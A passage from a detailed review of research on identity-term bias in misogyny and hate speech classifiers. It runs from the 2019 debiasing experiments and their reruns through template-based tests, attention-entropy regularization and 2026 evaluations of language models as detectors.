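Nozza and colleagues compare USE_T with Debiased_length term by term in heatmaps. Subgroup AUC improved for all twelve terms. BPSN AUC improved for nine, so over-flagging did not decrease by that measure for the other three. They report a similar improvement in BNSP AUC. The average equality gaps shifted slightly but never reached zero.

Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini discuss "women" in more detail, as one of the most frequent terms. Its subgroup AUC rose to 0.72, and its BPSN and BNSP AUCs also improved. Its two equality gaps, apparently measured after debiasing, are both positive. The classifier got better at separating "appreciate women" from "hit women", but the word "women" still raised the misogyny score.

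The heatmaps show the best result for each classifier, which Nozza and colleagues chose "for the sake of a fair comparison". If they picked from all the runs in their plots, the comparison favours debiasing, because they had 100 runs of Debiased_length and ten of USE_T. Even if the two were equally good, the best of 100 runs would typically beat the best of ten by about one standard deviation. Comparing averages over all runs would have been fairer.

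### The 2022 rerun

Attanasio and colleagues, including Nozza, later retrained USE_T and a debiased version as baselines for a new method. They kept the original settings and averaged the results over ten runs. They do not specify whether the debiased version was the one balanced by length.

| (in %) | No debiasing | Debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC, average over terms | 49.83 | 50.27 |
| BPSN and BNSP AUC, average over terms | 49.83 | 50.21 |
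| F1 on misogynous templates | 51.33 | 29.31 |
| Weighted F1 on templates | 49.97 | 45.40 |
| F1 on misogynous test tweets | 71.62 | 69.37 |
| Weighted F1 on test tweets | 72.29 | 71.43 |

F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are misogynous with the share of misogynous texts that the classifier flags. Weighted F1 averages this figure with the corresponding one for harmless texts. On the test tweets, the results are consistent with the 72% accuracy from 2019. On the templates, both classifiers did no better than chance at telling phrases like "appreciate women" from phrases like "hit women".

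The F1 figures also reveal roughly how many templates each classifier flagged. Let *r* be the share of misogynous templates that it flags and *f* the share of harmless ones. Half of the templates are misogynous, so

$$F1_{\text{misogynous}} = \frac{2r}{1 + r + f} \qquad F1_{\text{harmless}} = \frac{2(1-f)}{3 - r - f}$$

and the weighted F1 is the mean of the two. Solving for *r* and *f* gives approximate values, since the published figures are averages over ten runs:

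| Share of templates flagged | No debiasing | Debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 53% | 20% |
| Misogynous | 53% | 21% |

Debiasing reduced false positives by more than half, but it reduced correct detections by just as much. The classifier flagged fewer sentences whether or not they were misogynous, so the false positive rates alone would make the method look much more successful than it was.

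The 2019 classifier had an AUC of 0.63 on the templates, where chance is 0.5, and Attanasio and colleagues do not explain why theirs did so much worse. The cause could be a different encoder version or a difference in the code, but neither paper contains evidence for this. Until someone finds the cause, the rerun is a reason to doubt the small gains in template AUC from 2019. It does not disprove those gains, because debiasing may work differently on a classifier that already scores above chance on the templates.

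### Objections to adding data

Attanasio and colleagues raise three objections to debiasing with extra harmless examples. One is that the method takes a lot of work and computation, because researchers have to filter a large dataset and then train on more text. This is a minor problem for USE_T, which needed only a few thousand labelled tweets and has a single layer to train, but a bigger one for large language models.

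Researchers must also know in advance which terms to balance. Attanasio and colleagues illustrate the risk of omitting terms with another list-based method, which reduces the importance of listed identity terms during training. When they removed "woman" and "women" from the list, the average subgroup AUC on the misogyny templates fell from 78% to 69%. Nozza and colleagues' list has a similar gap because it omits "female".

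The third objection is that the added tweets contain the same terms as the test sentences, which "inevitably (but somewhat unfairly)" improves the results. Nozza and colleagues used their list both to choose the tweets and to build the templates, so their test cannot show whether the benefit extends to other words for women. They could have checked this by balancing the training data for six of the terms and testing on the other six. The overlap is a problem mainly in comparisons with methods that use no list. There is good reason to train on the twelve words if the only goal is to correct a classifier's response to them.

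The content of the added texts also matters. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) trained sexism classifiers partly on sexist tweets that crowd workers had made harmless with as few edits as possible. They tested the classifiers on real posts with gendered words. For a classifier based on the language model BERT, including the edited tweets in training raised the share of non-sexist posts flagged as sexist from 16% to 37% and lowered the share of sexist posts missed from 64% to 33%.

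The opposite happened to USE_T, even though the new examples were all harmless in both cases. One likely reason is that an editor can often make a sexist tweet harmless by changing the gendered word. The word then appears only in the sexist version, so it becomes stronger evidence of sexism. Sen and colleagues also replaced some of the original harmless tweets instead of adding to them, and half of their new training data was sexist, compared with 44% before. Nozza and colleagues added harmless tweets that contained the identity term, which lowered the share of misogynous tweets in the training data.

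## How later research used the test and what it found

### An Italian version as a competition

The test became part of a competition in 2020, when AMI returned to Evalita with tweets in Italian. Fersini, Nozza and colleagues set two subtasks. In subtask A, teams had to find misogynous and aggressive tweets. In subtask B, teams also had to classify template sentences with terms such as "moglie" (wife) and "fidanzata" (girlfriend). The Italian test set has 18 terms and 1,908 sentences, half of them misogynous. The organisers also provided 2,014 labelled template sentences for training.

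Half of the score for subtask B came from ordinary tweets and half from the templates:

$$\text{Score}_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{tweets}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\big[\overline{\text{Subgroup}} + \overline{\text{BPSN}} + \overline{\text{BNSP}}\big]$$

The bars mark averages over the 18 terms. Fersini and colleagues print the formula without the division by three, which would give a perfect system a score of 2. The published scores run from 0.60 to 0.88, so they probably did divide by three. The BPSN and BNSP averages are equal on a test set of this design, so a third of the score depends on a single number.

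The winner was Jigsaw, the Google team behind Perspective, a service that scores comments for toxicity. In *Jigsaw @ AMI and HaSpeeDe2*, Lees, Sorensen and Kivlichan (2020) describe two entries, each a majority vote of several versions of BERT trained on the Italian tweets. The first scored 0.649 in subtask B, not far above the organisers' simple word-based baseline (0.602). For the second, the team added the synthetic training sentences and about 11,000 sentences from Italian Wikipedia that contained the test's terms, all labelled as harmless. This raised the score to 0.883. In subtask A, which used only real tweets, the score rose from 0.738 to 0.741.

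Nearly all of the gain must therefore have come from the templates. If both entries had an AUC between 0.8 and 0.9 on tweets, the average of the three template AUCs rose from 0.4–0.5, which is no better than chance, to 0.87–0.97.

This is weak evidence of fairness on real text. As in 2019, the team added texts containing the words used in the test, which it took from a file supplied with the test data. The system also trained on sentences like those in the test. The synthetic training set has 1,007 sentences of each class, which is 19 × 53, and the test set has 954 of each, which is 18 × 53. Both sets probably combine their terms with 53 harmless and 53 misogynous templates, quite possibly the same ones. If they are the same, the system had already seen each test sentence with a different word in the gap.

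A later result suggests that the synthetic sentences mattered more than the Wikipedia ones. Attanasio and colleagues include a debiased Jigsaw system among their baselines and say it was trained with extra Wikipedia sentences, but don't mention synthetic ones. Its weighted F1 on the Italian templates was only 47%, about what random guessing would achieve. If they left out the synthetic sentences, the Wikipedia sentences alone did little to improve performance on the test.

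Lees and colleagues warn that "judging based only upon synthetic data is probably unwise". They relied on it because the terms were too rare in the real test tweets for a separate analysis. Their text names "donna" (woman) as the one term with a much lower subgroup AUC in nearly all of their models, but in their heat map the weak term seems to be "nonne" (grandmothers), with values from 0.44 to 0.95. That would fit the finding by Fersini and colleagues that all teams together misclassified about 39% of the sentences with "nonna" (grandmother). The training tweets probably rarely mention grandmothers, so the systems may have made these errors because the word was unfamiliar, not because they had learned to associate it with misogyny.

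Fersini and colleagues conclude that fair models need a debiasing strategy suited to the domain. However, only Jigsaw explicitly tried one, and the runner-up scored 0.818 by combining a language model with lists of misogynous words.

### Removing words one at a time

Godoy and Tommasel searched the English tweets from 2018, rather than the templates, for the words that made a classifier biased. They used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the words in a text. A word's share is the average change in the prediction when the word is added to the possible combinations of the other words. "Women" raised a tweet's misogyny score but had less influence than the strongest slur.

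They then removed the most influential words one at a time, trained the random forest without each of them, and calculated the AUC metrics on the real test tweets. Removing "women" slightly improved the overall ranking, as mentioned earlier, but lowered all three metrics for the word:

| (in %) | All words | Without "women" |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | 61.02 | 56.50 |
| BPSN AUC | 61.26 | 59.89 |
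| BNSP AUC | 60.74 | 51.12 |

Their text does not quite match these figures. They write in one passage that removing "women" improved the model, and in another that they observed no improvement. The first passage refers to the overall AUC, which also covers pairs where neither tweet contains "women". The ranking of those pairs must have improved enough to outweigh the three losses.

The fall in BPSN AUC counts against the idea that the word itself causes the over-flagging. With "women" removed from its inputs, the classifier became slightly worse at ranking harmless tweets with the word below misogynous tweets without it. Other words in those harmless tweets must have been raising their scores. The much larger fall in BNSP AUC means the classifier also lost useful evidence about misogynous tweets.

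Removing "woman" also lowered all three metrics in a collection of Urban Dictionary definitions. In a third dataset, of aggressive posts, removing "gay" raised all three. Deleting a word can evidently help or hurt, depending on the data. Godoy and Tommasel give no error bars, and they caution that words interact, so removing them one at a time cannot show which ones cause bias.

### A method without a word list

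Attanasio and colleagues wanted to reduce bias without choosing in advance which words to treat. Their method, entropy-based attention regularization, changes how BERT uses context. In each of its twelve layers, BERT recomputes the representation of every token (a word or part of a word) as a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the text. These weights are called attention. If most of the attention for the token "girl" is on "girl" itself, its representation will be much the same in a compliment as in a threat, and the classifier may come to rely on the word alone.

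Entropy measures how widely a token spreads its attention. If token *i* gives the weight $a_{i,j}$ to token *j*, its attention entropy is

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{i,j}\log a_{i,j}$$

Entropy is highest when all the attention weights are equal. BERT has several sets of attention weights in each layer, so the researchers average them. They then rescale the result with a softmax function, which makes the weights more even. The method therefore works with small differences in entropy. In a text of four tokens, equal attention gives an entropy of 1.39, and attention to a single token gives 1.27, when it would give 0 without the rescaling.

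Training normally minimises a classification loss $\mathcal{L}_C$, which is high when the predictions do not fit the labels. Attanasio and colleagues subtract the average entropy $H^{\ell}$ of the tokens in each layer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C - \alpha \sum_{\ell} H^{\ell}$$

Training can now lower the loss either by improving the predictions or by spreading attention more widely, and the constant α sets the balance between the two. The sum covers every token in every training text, so the method doesn't need a list of identity terms.

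On the English test set from 2019, they compared the method with the list-based one mentioned earlier, by Kennedy and colleagues, whose list has 24 terms:

| (in %) | Subgroup AUC | BPSN and BNSP AUC | Weighted F1 on test tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 70.97 | 66.62 | 69.60 |
| BERT with entropy term | 80.08 | 75.18 | 70.90 |
| BERT with word list | 78.11 | 76.60 | 57.39 |
| BERT with word list, without "woman" and "women" | 68.58 | 67.38 | 51.14 |

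Even plain BERT did far better on the templates than either version of the 2019 classifier did when the same researchers reran it. Switching to a stronger language model helped more than adding tweets did.

The word-list method had slightly higher BPSN and BNSP AUCs than the entropy method, but its results varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 37% compared with 13%. It also lost about 12 points on ordinary tweets. "Woman" and "women" were the only words on its list that occurred in the evaluation data, so removing them simulates a list that leaves out terms for women altogether. Without them, the method's subgroup AUC was lower than plain BERT's. This is good evidence that the method depends on its list, but removing both words is a harsher test than leaving out one or two of several relevant words.

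The entropy method improved the ranking of the templates, but it does not seem to have reduced the number of false positives. Weighted F1 on the templates rose from 58.19% to 62.59%, and F1 on the misogynous ones rose from 64.61% to 70.58%. Plain BERT flagged an estimated 56% of the harmless templates and 75% of the misogynous ones, compared with about 57% and 86% with the entropy term. These estimates are calculated from F1 scores averaged over ten runs, but they fit the researchers' own report that false negatives fell by about 15% on average. The method mostly helped BERT catch phrases like "hit women", and BERT still flagged phrases like "appreciate women" more than half the time.

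Attention entropy can also help find suspicious words. Attanasio and colleagues trained BERT without the extra term and listed the tokens with the lowest average entropy. For the English misogyny data, "girls" came first, and the top ten also included slurs, "shut", "stupid" and "trying". A handwritten list of identity terms would probably include "girls" but not "trying". The researchers advise against building new models from such lists alone, because the lists depend on the dataset and can miss harmful terms.

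On the Italian template test set, the subgroup AUC was 47.30% for plain BERT and 48.59% with the entropy term, both slightly below chance. The same classifiers did well on real Italian tweets, with weighted F1 scores of 81.57% and 83.29%. Their skill at classifying tweets evidently did not carry over to the templates, and the low template scores, like those from 2019, may have little to do with identity terms.

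### Language models in 2026

A user can now ask a general-purpose language model whether a text is hateful without first training it on labelled tweets. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four such models on HateCheck, a set of test sentences from 2021. They used 421 templates, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, that exist in identical form for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. For each group, they took the error on each template, subtracted the average error for the other six groups on that template, and averaged the differences across templates.

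The models were DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, all from Chinese developers. Each had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) of at least 95% on HateCheck as a whole. The excess errors for women were:

| (percentage points) | Missed hateful statements | Harmless statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | +8.3 | −0.3 |
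| DeepSeek Flash | +4.4 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +1.6 | −1.2 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | +0.6 | +1.4 |

None of the models clearly flagged harmless statements about women more often than those about the other groups. The 95% interval for MiniMax's +1.4 includes zero, and GLM flagged harmless statements about women slightly less often than the rest. The models tend to miss hatred of women, which is the opposite of the error that worried Nozza and colleagues in 2019.

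Hy4, for example, classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. On 30 templates, it missed hate speech against women but not against every other group, and Wang and Song found this kind of contrast in its explanations for 22 of them. A model's explanation may not reveal what caused its decision, but the labels did differ between sentences that were identical except for the group named. Adding a definition of hate speech that names sex as a protected characteristic reduced the excess to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant.

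Wang and Song write that differences in over-flagging largely vanish when the sentences are the same for every group. The one that remained was GLM's excess false positive rate for Black people, which was 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. They attribute it to slurs that members of a group have reclaimed, but none of the 421 shared templates contain reclaimed slurs. Such slurs can explain why the gap was larger before they controlled for wording, but not why some of it remained. With only 96 harmless templates, 3.6 points amounts to three or four sentences.

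Like the 2019 test set, the comparison has no words for men, so it would miss an error that affected all seven groups equally. High overall accuracy limits how large such an error could be on these sentences. Wang and Song did not test models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so the results are not direct evidence about those models.

Older detectors may still badly over-flag identity terms. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) reran a benchmark that tests hate speech detectors on text written by language models. Eight of the nine detectors they tested did poorly on text about gay people because of false positives. They report that Perspective correctly flagged 87 such texts and wrongly flagged 508. One of the harmless texts begins "Gay people are awesome", which is very close to the example Dixon and colleagues used in 2017.

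These numbers should be read with caution because the benchmark can contain at most 324 texts per group in the original dataset and 486 in the enlarged one, so the 595 flagged texts cannot all belong to a single group. Becker and colleagues also did not find the problem when they repeated the analysis with the original study's results, and they attribute it to the thresholds they had chosen. The choice of threshold can explain why a text with a high score becomes a false positive, but not why harmless texts about one group score higher than those about other groups.

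Another complication is that people labelled the original texts, while a language model, GPT-5-mini, labelled the newly generated ones. The caption of the chart of results by group names the original dataset, so the finding about gay people may rest on human labels. If the finding came from the new texts instead, GPT-5-mini's errors would probably have hidden false positives. In a check of 900 texts, GPT-5-mini labelled 58 harmless texts hateful and 19 hateful texts harmless. A detector that wrongly flagged one of those 58 would have appeared to be right.

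Newer models also look less reliable on real comments than on HateCheck. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects, mostly from discussions about marriage, work and the roles of men and women. Three native speakers labelled each comment as sexist or not. Depending on the test set, 71% to 86% of the disagreements between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and the majority label were false positives, even though the model's prompt contained the annotators' definition of sexism.

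Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 89 harmless comments that the model flagged but two smaller classifiers, trained on the annotators' labels, did not. Of these, 35 gave religious advice or advice about modesty, and 22 were neutral debate about gender roles, money or law. Some readers would call advice on how women should dress sexist, so part of the disagreement may be about what counts as sexism. The neutral debates are closer to the error described in the 2019 paper. But the researchers did not replace the words for women with other terms, so their results cannot show whether particular words triggered the flags.

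Nozza's recent work concerns misogyny that a classifier is likely to miss. In *RAGing Against Misogyny*, Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues (2026), including Nozza, studied comments that express contempt through irony, insinuation or cultural references. They gave a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, background material from Wikipedia, slang dictionaries or feminist books, and asked it to detect and explain the misogyny.

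Of 1,120 Italian Facebook comments, the model recognised 89.1% as misogynous when given the headline of the news article under discussion, and 92.3% when also given passages from feminist books. Of 2,344 English texts, it recognised 96.6% without background material but only 72.3% with the book passages. In both languages, human judges more often preferred the explanations written with background material.

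Every text in both datasets is misogynous, so Crescenzi and colleagues could measure only recall, the share of misogynous texts that the model finds. A model that labelled every text misogynous, even a harmless one like "You are a woman", would score 100%. They would need harmless comments too, ideally from discussions of the same news articles, to find out whether background material also causes false alarms.
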